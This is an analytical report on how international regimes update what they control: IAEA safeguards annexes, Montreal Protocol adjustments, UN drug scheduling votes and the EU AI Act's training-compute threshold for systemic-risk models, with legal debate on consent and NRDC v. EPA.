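| Year | Added to the suppliers' trigger list, absent from Annex II |
|---|---|
| 1997 | Reactor internals; heat exchangers; neutron detectors; complete systems for upgrading heavy water |
| 2000 | Systems for converting uranium dioxide to uranium tetrachloride |
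| 2007 | Special shut-off and control valves |
| 2013 | External thermal shields; neutron measurement systems for reprocessing; solidification or liquefaction stations; ammonia synthesis converters |

Four of the ten date from the year in which the Board approved the protocol, so the annex was behind almost from the start.

Some of the gaps mean that states must report one stage of a process but not another. Electromagnetic separation, one way to enrich uranium, uses uranium tetrachloride as its feed material. Annex II covers much of the separation equipment but not the systems that make the feed. Reactors that use heavy water need equipment to restore its purity, a process called upgrading. Under Annex I, a state must report upgrading heavy water at home, but Annex II does not require it to report selling a complete upgrading system to another country. Annex II also omits technology (know-how)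 and software, which the suppliers' list covers.

In *The Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol*, Mayhew (2023) reports on a study of 38 technologies that the annexes miss or describe poorly. The study examined 12 of them in detail, but he does not recommend adding all 12. He suggests that experts might also remove entries, such as nuclear-grade graphite, which has become much easier to obtain. Other entries depend on old standards. The entry for coolant pumps refers to an American engineering code that has been revised since 1997, so an exporter could fail to report a pump built to the newer version.

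Annex II also contains a numerical threshold with a flaw that changing the number would not fix. It exempts "zero energy reactors", defined as those designed to produce no more than 100 grams of plutonium a year. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount from which someone might make a bomb. A reactor at the limit would take 80 years to produce that much, so the exemption spares exporters of small research reactors some paperwork at little risk. But the limit applies only to plutonium. Reactors running on thorium produce uranium-233, which can also be used in a weapon, and Annex II does not explicitly cover them. The 2006 computer formula similarly left out processors that worked only with shorter numbers.

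### Why nobody has used the power

Specialists mostly blame politics for the lack of a review. The Board came closest to one in 2005, when it set up Committee 25 to look for ways to strengthen safeguards. In 2006 the Secretariat suggested that the committee recommend a working group on the annexes. The committee met six times in two years and could not agree on any recommendations. Mayhew notes that governments largely saw the committee as a political exercise, and the panel that Sevini and colleagues summarise calls it an example of how not to run a technical review.

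Reaching agreement has not become easier. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Editorial Preface* (2026) reports that NPT members agreed on nothing of substance at any of the three meetings held between 2023 and 2025 to prepare for the latest review conference. In 2023, Russia and Iran objected even to the chair's factual summary.

Politics explains the lack of updates since 2005 better than the lack of updates before then. Half of the ten missing entries were on the suppliers' list by 2000, when the protocol was new and relations between Russia and the West were easier, yet no government asked for an update. The same Board had amended the voluntary reporting list twice in three years. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which includes Russia and China, kept revising its lists by consensus throughout.

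A difference in routine probably explains part of this. The suppliers' experts meet regularly, and a government with a proposal can put it on the agenda of the next meeting. The IAEA has no standing group for the annexes, so somebody must first persuade the Board to create one. Sevini and colleagues report that the Secretariat and the member states would each prefer the other to act first. But the suppliers are 48 exporting countries with similar interests, while the IAEA has more than 170 members, so a standing group there might have met every year without agreeing on anything.

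Few governments would gain much from an update to Annex II. The suppliers already control the newer items through their own lists, so an amended annex would give them more reporting to do and would mainly benefit the IAEA's analysts. Governments outside the group have reason to distrust a list that the exporters wrote. Mayhew warns that the working group would have to deal with this distrust, and notes that Annex II has been legally independent of the trigger list since 1997.

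Some states also fear that an amendment would force them to change their own laws, as Canada had to after the 2019 change to the chemical schedules. Article 16 would give them only four months to do so.

The working group's habit of consensus is a weaker explanation. The Board needs only the group's advice, so a lone objector could not legally prevent an amendment. A majority of the Board may still hesitate to impose new duties on every state with a protocol. A quarter of the states with comprehensive agreements have no protocol, including a couple with large nuclear industries, and a contested vote would do little to encourage them to adopt one.

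Each year without an update also makes the next attempt harder. A working group would now have to cover 25 years of technology at once, and Goodman and Stern observe that governments have come to see the "simplified" procedure as a significant hurdle. Mayhew recommends regular reviews, whether or not they lead to changes, so that invoking Article 16 does not itself become a political act. A fixed schedule would also remove the question of who has to move first. But Article 16 sets no date for a review, so the Board would have to adopt the schedule itself.

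Other proposals try to build support before asking the Board for a decision. The panel favoured informal talks between the Secretariat and a few countries that have the technology, then a briefing open to all members, and a formal working group only near the end. This would reduce the risk of another Committee 25, although governments left out of the early talks might object that the exporters had again written the list. Goodman and Stern suggest starting with the voluntary reporting scheme, whose list the Board can update without a working group. States could then try out the newer entries before accepting them as binding. The scheme would first have to be revived, because 35 states and the European Union had signed up to it by 2022 but few had submitted reports.

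## Ozone and drug treaties, where a majority vote can change what is controlled

The IAEA's Board has never used its power to change what states must report. Two regimes outside arms control give a majority of states similar powers, and states do use them. The parties to the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, have changed its limits on industry at seven meetings, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol*. A United Nations commission adds drugs to the lists of two treaties in most years. Both regimes can impose a new duty on a state that voted against it, which few arms control agreements allow. The Chemical Weapons Convention does, but its members adopted the 2019 changes to its schedules by consensus.

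### How the Montreal Protocol changes its limits

The Montreal Protocol, signed in 1987, adds firm limits to the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. It caps each country's production and consumption of each listed chemical at a set percentage of their levels in a baseline year, with consumption defined as production plus imports minus exports. The first list included the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then common in refrigerators and spray cans.

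The 1987 text would have cut CFCs in developed countries to 80 per cent of their 1986 level from July 1993 and to 50 per cent from July 1998. The parties later lowered the limit to 25 per cent from 1994 and zero from 1996 through adjustments, a procedure in Article 2, paragraph 9 that requires no ratification. Lawreader, a legal database, reproduces the current text.

An adjustment starts with expert panels, which review the science, the environmental effects and the available technology at least every four years. Based on these assessments, the parties may change the size and timing of the cuts. They may also change a chemical's ozone-depleting potential, a measure of how much damage a kilogram of it does compared with a kilogram of a common CFC. The secretariat must circulate a proposal at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.

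At the meeting the parties must first try for consensus. If that fails, they can adopt the adjustment by two thirds of those present and voting, including a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. If 150 developing and 48 other countries vote, the proposal needs 132 votes, with at least 76 from the developing countries and 25 from the others. Twenty-four developed countries could therefore block a proposal that the other 174 states support.

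The 1987 text instead required the two-thirds majority to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals, which favoured the largest users. A 1990 amendment, published by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, replaced this requirement with the double majority, which gave developing countries their own power to block adjustments. The parties have so far settled every adjustment by consensus, so they have never used either voting rule.

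An adjustment adopted by the parties normally binds all of them six months after the UN Secretary-General notifies them. A state that disagrees cannot opt out. It can leave the Protocol on a year's notice, but the remaining parties restrict trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside it.

Notification adds some weeks to the six months. The adjustments of 29 June 1990 took effect 251 days later, on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). Those of 7 December 1995 took 242 days, by the dates in the UN's *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). Including the six months' notice, a government with a proposal ready can get the limits changed for the whole world in about fourteen months. The nerve agent changes took about twenty months (600 days) from proposal to entry into force.

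### The 2007 decision on HCFCs

Manufacturers replaced many CFCs with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which damage the ozone layer less. By 2007 the parties had agreed to end the use of HCFCs, but production in developing countries was growing. IISD (2008), a research institute that follows environmental negotiations, links part of the growth to the Kyoto Protocol. The protocol's carbon credit scheme paid factories to destroy a greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product of making HCFCs, so a factory could profit from making more HCFCs.

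The parties received six proposals for a faster schedule, as the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported from the talks. Crook (2008), in *United States supports expedited accelerate phase-out of HCFCs*, credits the successful one to the United States. All 191 parties accepted the result by consensus in September 2007. Down To Earth's *Montreal Protocol aims early phase-out of HCFCs* (2007) reported that it moved the end dates forward by a decade, to 2020 for developed countries and 2030 for developing ones. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIX/6* gives the steps, as cuts from each country's baseline:

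| Year | Developed countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 75% | |
| 2013 | | Freeze at the average of 2009 and 2010 |
| 2015 | 90% | 10% |
| 2020 | Phase-out, except 0.5% a year for servicing until 2030 | 35% |
| 2025 | | 67.5% |
| 2030 | | Phase-out, except an average of 2.5% a year for servicing until 2040 |

Servicing means topping up existing equipment. A developing country with a baseline of 1,000 tonnes could use 1,000 tonnes in 2013, 900 from 2015, 650 from 2020 and 325 from 2025. From 2030 to 2040 it may use an average of 25 tonnes a year.

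The adjustment took effect on 14 May 2008, less than eight months after the meeting. No parliament had to approve it as a treaty change, although it determined when factories in every member state had to stop making a widely used product. *Landmark Agreement To Strengthen Montreal Protocol Provides Powerful Climate Mitigation* estimated that it could also prevent greenhouse gas emissions equal to 16 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2040.

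To reach consensus, the parties agreed in the same decision that the Protocol's Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries help developing ones comply, would receive enough money to cover all the agreed extra costs. They also promised to review the servicing allowances in 2015 and 2025. Developing countries could have blocked the proposal in a vote, and this funding gave them a reason not to. The double-majority rule may therefore have influenced the terms even though nobody called a vote.

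### Why HFCs needed a new amendment

Many manufacturers then turned to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). These do not destroy ozone, but many are powerful greenhouse gases, and the Protocol did not list them. Under Article 2, paragraph 10, the parties can add a substance only through the amendment procedure of the Vienna Convention. They used this procedure in October 2016 to adopt the Kigali Amendment. The British foreign ministry (FCDO) published the official text in *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024).

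Two thirds of the parties voting can adopt an amendment too, but it binds only the states that ratify it.

Ratification of the Kigali Amendment has taken years. At the end of October 2024, 160 of the 198 parties had ratified it, and the head of the UNEP Ozone Secretariat urged the rest to do so by its tenth anniversary in October 2026. The count reached 169 in November 2025, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/17* (2025). Madagascar became the 174th on 10 August 2026, as IIR's *Madagascar joins global effort against climate change* (2026) reports, so 24 parties had still not ratified two months before the anniversary. Most countries did join by this slower route, but the 2007 adjustment took effect for every party on the same day.

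Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can add a chemical to its list without ratification, but a new entry only supplements a general ban. The Montreal Protocol has no general ban on harmful gases, so a country may make as much of a gas as it likes until that gas is listed. Adding a gas to the list therefore creates a new restriction.

The parties gave voting a larger role in changing the numbers. The Montreal Protocol's percentages, like the Kyoto targets, are the commitment itself, yet the parties can tighten them by vote. Such an adjustment is a technical change, but it can force a factory to close. Governments have accepted once that a majority may lower a limit on industry, and an AI agreement would need them to accept the same for a compute threshold. They accepted it for a known set of chemicals, with substitutes available or expected and a fund to pay for the switch. The parties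 can now adjust the limits on HFCs too, for countries that have ratified their addition to the list.

### Drug schedules: WHO assesses and governments vote

The Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961 covers drugs including opioids, coca and cannabis. The Convention on Psychotropic Substances of 1971 covers mostly synthetic drugs, such as amphetamines and LSD. Each sorts drugs into four schedules, which determine how strictly countries must control them.

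The World Health Organization (WHO) has a committee of independent experts assess how a drug acts, whether people become dependent on it, what harm it does and whether it has medical uses. WHO then makes a recommendation to the Commission on Narcotic Drugs, whose 53 member states are elected by the UN's Economic and Social Council. The Commission's decision applies to all parties to the treaty, including the many that have no seat on the Commission.

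The two treaties differ in how much freedom they leave the Commission and the states that disagree with it:

| | 1961 convention | 1971 convention |
|---|---|---|
| Votes needed | Simple majority of members present and voting | Two thirds of all members, or 36 of 53 |
| Weight of WHO's findings | The Commission may accept or reject a recommendation but not substitute its own | Determinative on medical and scientific matters, but the Commission may weigh economic, social, legal and administrative factors and choose a different schedule |
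| Takes effect | When a state receives notice | 180 days after notice |
| Request for review by the Economic and Social Council | Within 90 days | Within 180 days |
| Opt-out | None | Partial, in exceptional circumstances |

The 1971 opt-out applies to decisions that add a substance. A state must explain in writing, within the 180 days, why it cannot apply all the controls for the substance's schedule. It must still apply a minimum set, including licences for manufacturers and traders, so the other states keep some protection.

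The 1961 convention has no such opt-out. A state that disagrees with a decision can appeal to the Council, which may confirm, alter or reverse it, but the decision stays in effect during the appeal. The state can also leave the treaty, as Bolivia did in 2012 over the requirement to end traditional coca chewing. Bolivia rejoined the following year with a reservation that protects the practice.

### The cannabis vote of December 2020

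The 1961 convention placed cannabis in Schedule I and in Schedule IV, which holds the Schedule I drugs that governments considered especially dangerous and of little medical value. In January 2019 WHO sent the Commission six recommendations on cannabis and related substances, including one to remove cannabis from Schedule IV. The Commission took almost two years to decide.

On 2 December 2020 the Commission on Narcotic Drugs accepted the deletion by 27 votes to 25, with one abstention (*Decision 63/17*, 2020). If one supporter had voted no, the vote would have tied 26–26 and the proposal would have failed. The Transnational Institute, a research and advocacy group, reports in *UN green lights medicinal cannabis but fails to challenge colonial legacy* that Russia had organised a bloc, including 15 voting members, against any change. Under the 1971 convention the proposal would have needed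 nine more votes, and under a consensus rule Russia could have stopped it alone.

The decision kept cannabis in Schedule I, so most controls stayed in place. According to Australia's Office of Drug Control, its main effect was to recognise that many countries use cannabis as medicine. A government that opposed the change could keep its own ban, because the conventions allow stricter national rules. A vote to relax a control therefore imposes less on the governments that opposed it than a vote to tighten one.

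The Commission rejected the other five recommendations. Cannabis Law Report's *And the result of the vote?* reports that one, on preparations of cannabidiol with traces of the intoxicating compound THC, lost by 43 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions. It attributes the defeat to ambiguous drafting and WHO's confusing answers to governments' questions. The Commission could not rewrite the recommendation, so any sound parts were rejected along with the badly drafted ones. The OPCW's Council had faced a similar choice over the Russian package of five chemical families, but Russia could revise its own proposal within months.

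### Three new drugs in March 2026

The same procedure can also be quick and uncontroversial. WHO's experts met from 20 to 22 October 2025 and recommended controls on three substances, and the Commission approved all three the following March. Two were nitazenes, synthetic opioids more potent than morphine and fentanyl. According to a UN (2026) transcript, the first nitazene passed by 48 to 0 with one abstention, and the second by 49 to 0. The third substance, a synthetic cannabinoid, needed 36 votes under the 1971 convention and also passed by 49 to 0.

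WHO also advised keeping the coca leaf in Schedule I. It had found no significant public health risk in traditional chewing or coca tea, but feared that looser rules would make cocaine production easier. The Commission did not need to vote because the experts had proposed no change (WHO 2026), so states that wanted the leaf removed had no proposal to support. Under the 1961 convention, governments can vote only on changes that WHO's experts recommend, though they can reject them.

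The Commission lists drugs one at a time, so chemists can get around a listing by slightly altering the molecule. China told the meeting that it already controls nitazenes and synthetic cannabinoids as whole classes. The OPCW's members took a similar approach in 2019 by listing families of nerve agents.

These votes went smoothly, unlike the Commission's other business. For decades its members had adopted their general resolutions by consensus, but IDPC's *Progress amidst uncertainty* (2026), a report by a network of drug policy organisations, found that every resolution in 2025 and 2026 went to a vote. The United States called for all the votes in 2025, and China and India also called for votes in 2026. Yet all three countries supported the three new listings in 2026. Scheduling decisions were probably less affected because they already had a voting rule and came with a separate assessment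 of the facts. It probably also helped that few governments defend synthetic opioids.

### Can a state consent to a rule it has not seen?

A state that ratifies one of these treaties agrees that others may later change its duties. Lawyers disagree about whether that is meaningful consent. Jutta Brunnée, an international lawyer, argued in *COPing with Consent* (2002) that formal consent is only part of what gives such rules their authority. Regular meetings of the parties produce much of the law under environmental treaties, some of it through decisions that are not formally binding. On her account, states come to treat these decisions as obligations because they took part in a process they regard as legitimate.

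Laurence Helfer's *Nonconsensual International Lawmaking* (2008) considers rules that bind states without their approval. If every state must consent, some can stay outside a treaty that cannot work without them, but a government bound by a rule it never wanted may ignore it. Helfer argues that states can avoid this trade-off when each gains from complying once the others comply. The 2007 adjustment fits his argument fairly well, since the fund covered developing countries' agreed costs and the trade restrictions made leaving unattractive. A limit on a weapon is a harder case, because a state may gain most by breaking it while its rivals comply.

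States also knew the terms on which they were consenting to later changes. A country that joined the Montreal Protocol did not know when future restrictions would take effect, but it knew which chemicals the parties could restrict without another ratification. A state that joins the drug conventions does not know which substances will be added, but it knows that WHO must assess them first. It would be much harder to argue that the parties had accepted an open-ended power to revise any part of either treaty.

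Domestic constitutions raise a separate problem. Curtis Bradley, an American legal scholar, argued in *International Delegations, the Structural Constitution, and Non-Self-Execution* (2003) that giving lawmaking power to international bodies can bypass the procedures that the US Constitution prescribes. He proposed that American courts presume that these bodies' decisions have no direct effect in domestic law until Congress implements them. The US Senate has protected its own role with milder measures, such as requiring the President to notify it of proposed additions to the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules.

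### NRDC v. EPA

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, took up the question in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), a case about methyl bromide, a pesticide that farmers inject into soil. In 1997 the parties to the Montreal Protocol had adjusted the treaty to require developed countries to stop producing and consuming the gas by 2005, except for uses the parties agreed were critical.

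The parties deadlocked over the exemptions in November 2003 and settled them at an extra meeting the following March. They allowed the United States 8,942 tonnes for critical uses, of which up to 7,659 could come from new production and the rest had to come from existing stocks. They also decided that countries should take their available stocks into account. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then permitted the full 7,659 tonnes of new production, although American stocks appeared to be at least as large as the whole allowance. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued the EPA, arguing that it had violated the parties' decisions.

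The court ruled against the NRDC, holding that decisions reached after ratification are "not 'law' within the meaning of the Clean Air Act", the statute that carries out the Protocol in the United States. It said that treating them as law would mean Congress had either delegated lawmaking to an international body or allowed treaty changes without the Senate. The judges avoided that constitutional question by reading the decisions as political commitments. They also noted that the other parties had not started the Protocol's non-compliance procedure against the United States. Judge Edwards, who agreed with the result, called the holding precise and limited.

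The ruling covers the parties' decisions on exemptions, which both sides accepted were not adjustments. Adjustments have a stronger legal basis because Article 2, paragraph 9 makes them binding on all parties, and the Clean Air Act defines the Montreal Protocol to include adjustments that the parties adopt. Congress therefore agreed in advance to changes in the Protocol its statute refers to. For methyl bromide, however, Congress told the EPA in 1998 to follow the Protocol's schedule as it stood on 21 October of that year and to be no stricter. If the parties later moved the ban to an earlier date, the United States would be bound internationally by that date, but this statute would keep the EPA from enforcing it.

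Duncan Hollis, a law professor who had advised the American delegation at the 2003 and 2004 meetings, criticised the ruling in a 2006 Opinio Juris post, *NRDC v. EPA*. He wrote that the court had considered only whether a decision was a political commitment or a rule that American judges can enforce. A decision can also bind the United States under international law without giving anyone a right to sue in American courts. He had never heard anyone at the meetings suggest that the decisions would entirely lack legal force. He also worried that the EPA might ignore the limits on exemptions, and that other courts might treat the rules of bodies such as the International Whaling Commission in the same way.

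Another commenter, David Livshiz, suggested that the judges may have been reacting to weak procedural safeguards in international rule-making. American agencies must normally publish a proposed rule and take public comments before it becomes law, and Livshiz favoured similar requirements for international regulators. Such requirements would answer part of the objection to advance consent but would lengthen the procedure.

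Hollis's reading is the more convincing account of what the parties had agreed, since the Protocol allows exemptions only to the extent that they "decide to permit" them. It would not necessarily have changed the outcome, because a rule can bind a government under international law without being enforceable in its own courts. But John Knox, another international lawyer, pointed out in reply to Hollis that a binding rule may also have been enforceable in US courts in this case, because the Clean Air Act itself allows exemptions only as far as they are consistent with the Protocol.

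Knox also asked what the court would do if someone sued the EPA for ignoring an adjustment. Under the Protocol's text, an adjustment is more than a political commitment. But enforcing one would raise the same constitutional objection, because the Senate does not vote on adjustments. The 2006 ruling did not settle that question, and an American court would face it again if Congress tied a statute to a compute threshold that an international body could change.

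## The EU AI Act's compute threshold and the Commission's power to change it

The European Union has already put a compute threshold into a statute and let the European Commission, which is not its legislature, change it. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, mostly regulates AI systems by their use, such as choosing between job applicants. General-purpose AI models, like the GPT models behind ChatGPT, can do many kinds of task, and other companies build them into their own products. The Act regulates these models by their capabilities, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date.

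The Act uses training compute as a stand-in for capabilities, which are hard to measure. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk", and the provider (the company that puts the model on the market) then takes on extra duties. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can change that number without a new law. It had not done so by late November 2026, although some governments had been asking for a change since at least July 2025.

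### What crossing the threshold means

Under the current text of Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model counts as posing systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. The Act presumes that a model has high impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. This standard rises as models improve, so a model that matched the best in 2024 may be far behind them in 2026 without any change in its own abilities. The compute threshold stays the same until the Commission changes it, and much of the argument about updating it comes from this mismatch.

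Besides fine-tuning, the recital counts the compute that a developer spends on generating synthetic data (training material that another model writes) towards the total.

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Above the threshold, a provider must also evaluate the model, partly by having testers attack it, assess and reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, from the German trade magazine Digital Magazin, describes this step as a change of regime because the duties do not increase gradually with compute.

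The threshold does not prohibit any model, so a company may train one with a hundred times as much compute and sell it in Europe as long as it meets these duties. A badly chosen number therefore does less damage than it would in a treaty that banned training runs above a threshold. If the number is too low, some companies do unnecessary testing and paperwork, and if it is too high, some capable models escape scrutiny unless the Commission designates them individually.

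The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could fine providers only from 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Reuters' *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) reported fines of up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover under the Act as a whole. The maximum for providers of general-purpose models is 15 million euros or 3 per cent of turnover, whichever is higher.

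### Notifying the Commission and contesting the presumption

Article 52 of the AI Act gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission once its model reaches the compute threshold or the provider learns that it will. Developers plan their compute before training starts, so they usually know well in advance. If a company reserves enough chips in March for a run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the two weeks start in March, even if the run does not pass the threshold until summer.

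When a provider notifies the Commission, it may argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The Commission accepts or rejects the argument. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on a law firm's blog, explains that under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines the argument must rest on the model's capabilities, so having few customers would not be enough on its own. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer, and in the guidelines the Commission expects the provider to meet the duties for systemic-risk models in the meantime.

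This is close to Heim and Koessler's proposal to use compute only as a first filter. It also lets the Commission correct for a threshold that is too low, one model at a time. But the word "exceptionally" suggests that the drafters expected few providers to succeed. If most models above the threshold are ordinary, the procedure would have to handle many cases that the Act describes as exceptions.

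### Changing the number by delegated act

Article 51(3) says that the Commission "shall" amend the thresholds "when necessary", so that they reflect the state of the art. It gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that could require a change. Despite the word "shall", the Commission judges when a change is necessary, and the article sets no date for a review. In a Q&A on general-purpose models, the Commission said that it could adjust the threshold, add others or do both.

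The Commission would change the threshold through a delegated act, which it also uses to update the EU's list of dual-use goods. Article 97 of the AI Act sets out the procedure. The Commission first consults experts named by each member state, whose advice does not bind it. It then adopts the act and notifies the European Parliament and the Council on the same day. Either can block the act within three months or extend that period by another three. If both say early that they will not object, the act can take effect sooner. A new threshold can therefore apply within about six months of adoption, compared with 600 days for the nerve agent changes.

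Under the EU's founding treaties, Parliament needs a majority of all its members (361 of 720) to object to a new threshold, and the Council needs a qualified majority, which takes account of population. A single government that dislikes the threshold cannot block it or opt out, but it can argue against it in the expert group, look for allies in the Council or ask the EU's Court of Justice to annul it.

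The Commission thus both does the technical work and makes the decision. Each member state nominates one commissioner, but commissioners may not take instructions from their governments. None of the international regimes in the earlier sections gives its secretariat that much power. The OPCW's Director-General evaluates proposals and the World Health Organization makes recommendations, but states decide. EU governments could accept the arrangement more easily because they already share a parliament and a court and have long delegated powers to the Commission.

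Parliament and the Council also kept some control over the Commission's power. It lasts for five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless either institution opposes the extension. Either can also revoke it at any time, effective the day after publication. Revocation leaves earlier delegated acts in force, however, so legislators who wanted to undo a new threshold would have to amend the Act.

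The EU treaties also limit what the Commission can change, since a delegated act can amend only the non-essential parts of a law. Raising the threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ would fit within that limit. Dropping compute and regulating models by their number of users probably would not, because Article 51(3) allows the Commission to amend thresholds and supplement benchmarks but does not mention removing the compute test.

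The lower compute threshold comes from the Commission's guidelines, not the Act. According to Digital Magazin, a model counts as general-purpose from 10²³ FLOP. A consultation paper in April 2025 had suggested 10²², and the final guidelines in July raised the figure tenfold. Neither Parliament nor the Council had a right to object. Setting the threshold in guidelines makes it easier to change but also weaker, because guidelines do not bind the courts.

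### Deciding about a single model

The Commission can also designate a single model as posing systemic risk without changing the compute threshold. Annex XIII to the AI Act lists the criteria it must consider, including the model's number of parameters, the quality and size of its training data, the compute used to train it, its types of input and output, its test results, and its reach. The Act presumes a large reach when at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. The recital also mentions a model's autonomy and the tools it can use.

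Suppose a company uses efficient methods to train a model with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half the threshold, and the model matches the leading ones on independent tests. The presumption would not apply, but the Commission could designate the model, and its provider would have the same duties as the provider of a model above the threshold. After six months, the provider could ask the Commission to reassess the designation if it had new and detailed reasons, and it could ask again six months after each refusal.

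The April 2025 instruction to Nvidia about its H20 chip similarly brought one product under control without moving a threshold. But the American government had published no criteria for that step, whereas a provider can read the criteria in Annex XIII in advance and argue about whether its model meets them. The Commission can also update the annex by delegated act, under the same rules on objection. It has commissioned studies on the subject, including *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), which its Joint Research Centre published.

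Outside scientists can prompt a designation. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page describes a group of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can send the Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk or meets the conditions of Article 51. An alert needs a simple majority of the members, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), a reproduction of the panel's rules. That is 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled.

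The Commission may investigate after an alert but doesn't have to. The panel has no vote on the threshold, but it advises on how to classify models, so it could recommend a new number. The OPCW's scientific advisers did something similar in 2018, when they recommended considering a change to the chemical schedules.

### A review without a result

Parliament and the Council agreed on the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2023, when few models had reached it. By June 2025, the research institute Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models that had reached it. Its count relies on estimates, because most developers do not publish how much compute they use. Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B is one of the better documented cases. Digital Magazin reports that the Austrian regulator RTR puts it at about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly four times the threshold.

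Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, a report for the regulatory news service MLex, wrote that the Commission would brief member states on its plans on 18 September. By the middle of 2025, France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare their own companies, such as France's Mistral, the best-known European developer of large models. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision and a way for providers to rebut the classification.

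In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarised an internal Commission note, seen by MLex, that ranked the measures still needed under the Act. The note listed a review of the compute threshold among the priorities for 2026. It ranked the criteria for systemic risk lower, though it was unclear whether that ruled out adopting them that year.

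Two months later the Commission still had not committed to an update, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. Experts and governments had urged one, and tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the coming months. Bertuzzi called the question an early test of whether the Act could keep up with the market and of how an adaptable rule can remain predictable for the companies it covers.

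The Commission did complete the first item on its February list. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, sets out how the Commission will examine models and fine their providers. The Commission can demand access to a model's weights (the parameters fixed in training), its source code and the systems that host it. Before appointing outside experts to evaluate a model, it must check their links with the provider over at least the previous twelve months. Providers have at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings. If the Commission suspects an infringement and sees an urgent danger, it can keep a model off the market even before it opens proceedings.

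Parliament and the Council could have changed the number that summer, when they were amending the Act through the Digital Omnibus, a law meant mainly to postpone the rules for high-risk systems. The text (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026) changes dozens of provisions but not Articles 51 to 55, and its new version of Article 97 keeps the Commission's power to change the threshold. The law firm Steptoe notes that the Omnibus also did not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models. In 2025 the Commission had preferred to keep the threshold out of the wider reform, so the legislators probably left it unchanged on purpose.

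The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, and it took effect on 27 July 2026. Amending the Act through the full legislative procedure took only about eight months because Parliament and the Council faced an August deadline for the high-risk rules. The Commission discussed the compute threshold over a longer period but did not change it, even though its delegated power lets it do so through a shorter procedure. On 23 November 2026 its website still gave the threshold as 10²⁵ FLOP, in a text consolidated to 27 July.

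The IAEA's Board has also left its power over the reporting annexes unused, for 29 years compared with the Commission's two. The Commission has less excuse in one respect, because it can take up the question without waiting for anyone else to raise it. But it did have reasons to wait. It could not fine anyone until August 2026, so an outdated threshold had few legal consequences. Those who had asked for a change also disagreed on what it should be, so any change would have disappointed some of them.

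### Raise it, keep it or measure something else

The case for raising the threshold starts from the Act's definition of systemic risk. The guidelines of the European Commission (2025) describe systemic risks as specific to the most advanced models, and a threshold that dozens of models have passed no longer identifies only those. The threshold also becomes cheaper to reach every year. A thousand of Nvidia's H200 chips running at full speed could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in less than four months, while a thousand A100s would need about a year. A smaller company can now cross the threshold with a model that nobody considers exceptional, and the AI Office has to spend staff time on it.

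Algorithmic progress is a reason to lower the threshold if the concern is what a model can do, regardless of how it compares with its rivals. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP after three years is as capable as one trained with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start. If the earlier model was worth testing for dangerous abilities, so is the later one, even if a hundred companies can build it.

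The recital lists algorithmic improvements as a reason to adjust the threshold but does not specify whether to raise or lower it. The text alone better supports raising it, because the Act ties high-impact capabilities to the most advanced models. But a regulator worried about a model that helps someone attack a power grid has little reason to stop checking for that ability once it becomes common.

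Keeping the threshold at 10²⁵ also has practical advantages. Companies plan large training runs long in advance and want to know which rules will apply. Raising it to 10²⁶ would release companies that have had to meet the duties since putting models between the two thresholds on the market after August 2025. If the Commission later lowered it again, it would be reimposing those duties on companies that had stopped preparing for them. A provider with an unremarkable model above 10²⁵ can use the rebuttal procedure, although the Commission would have to be willing to accept many such arguments.

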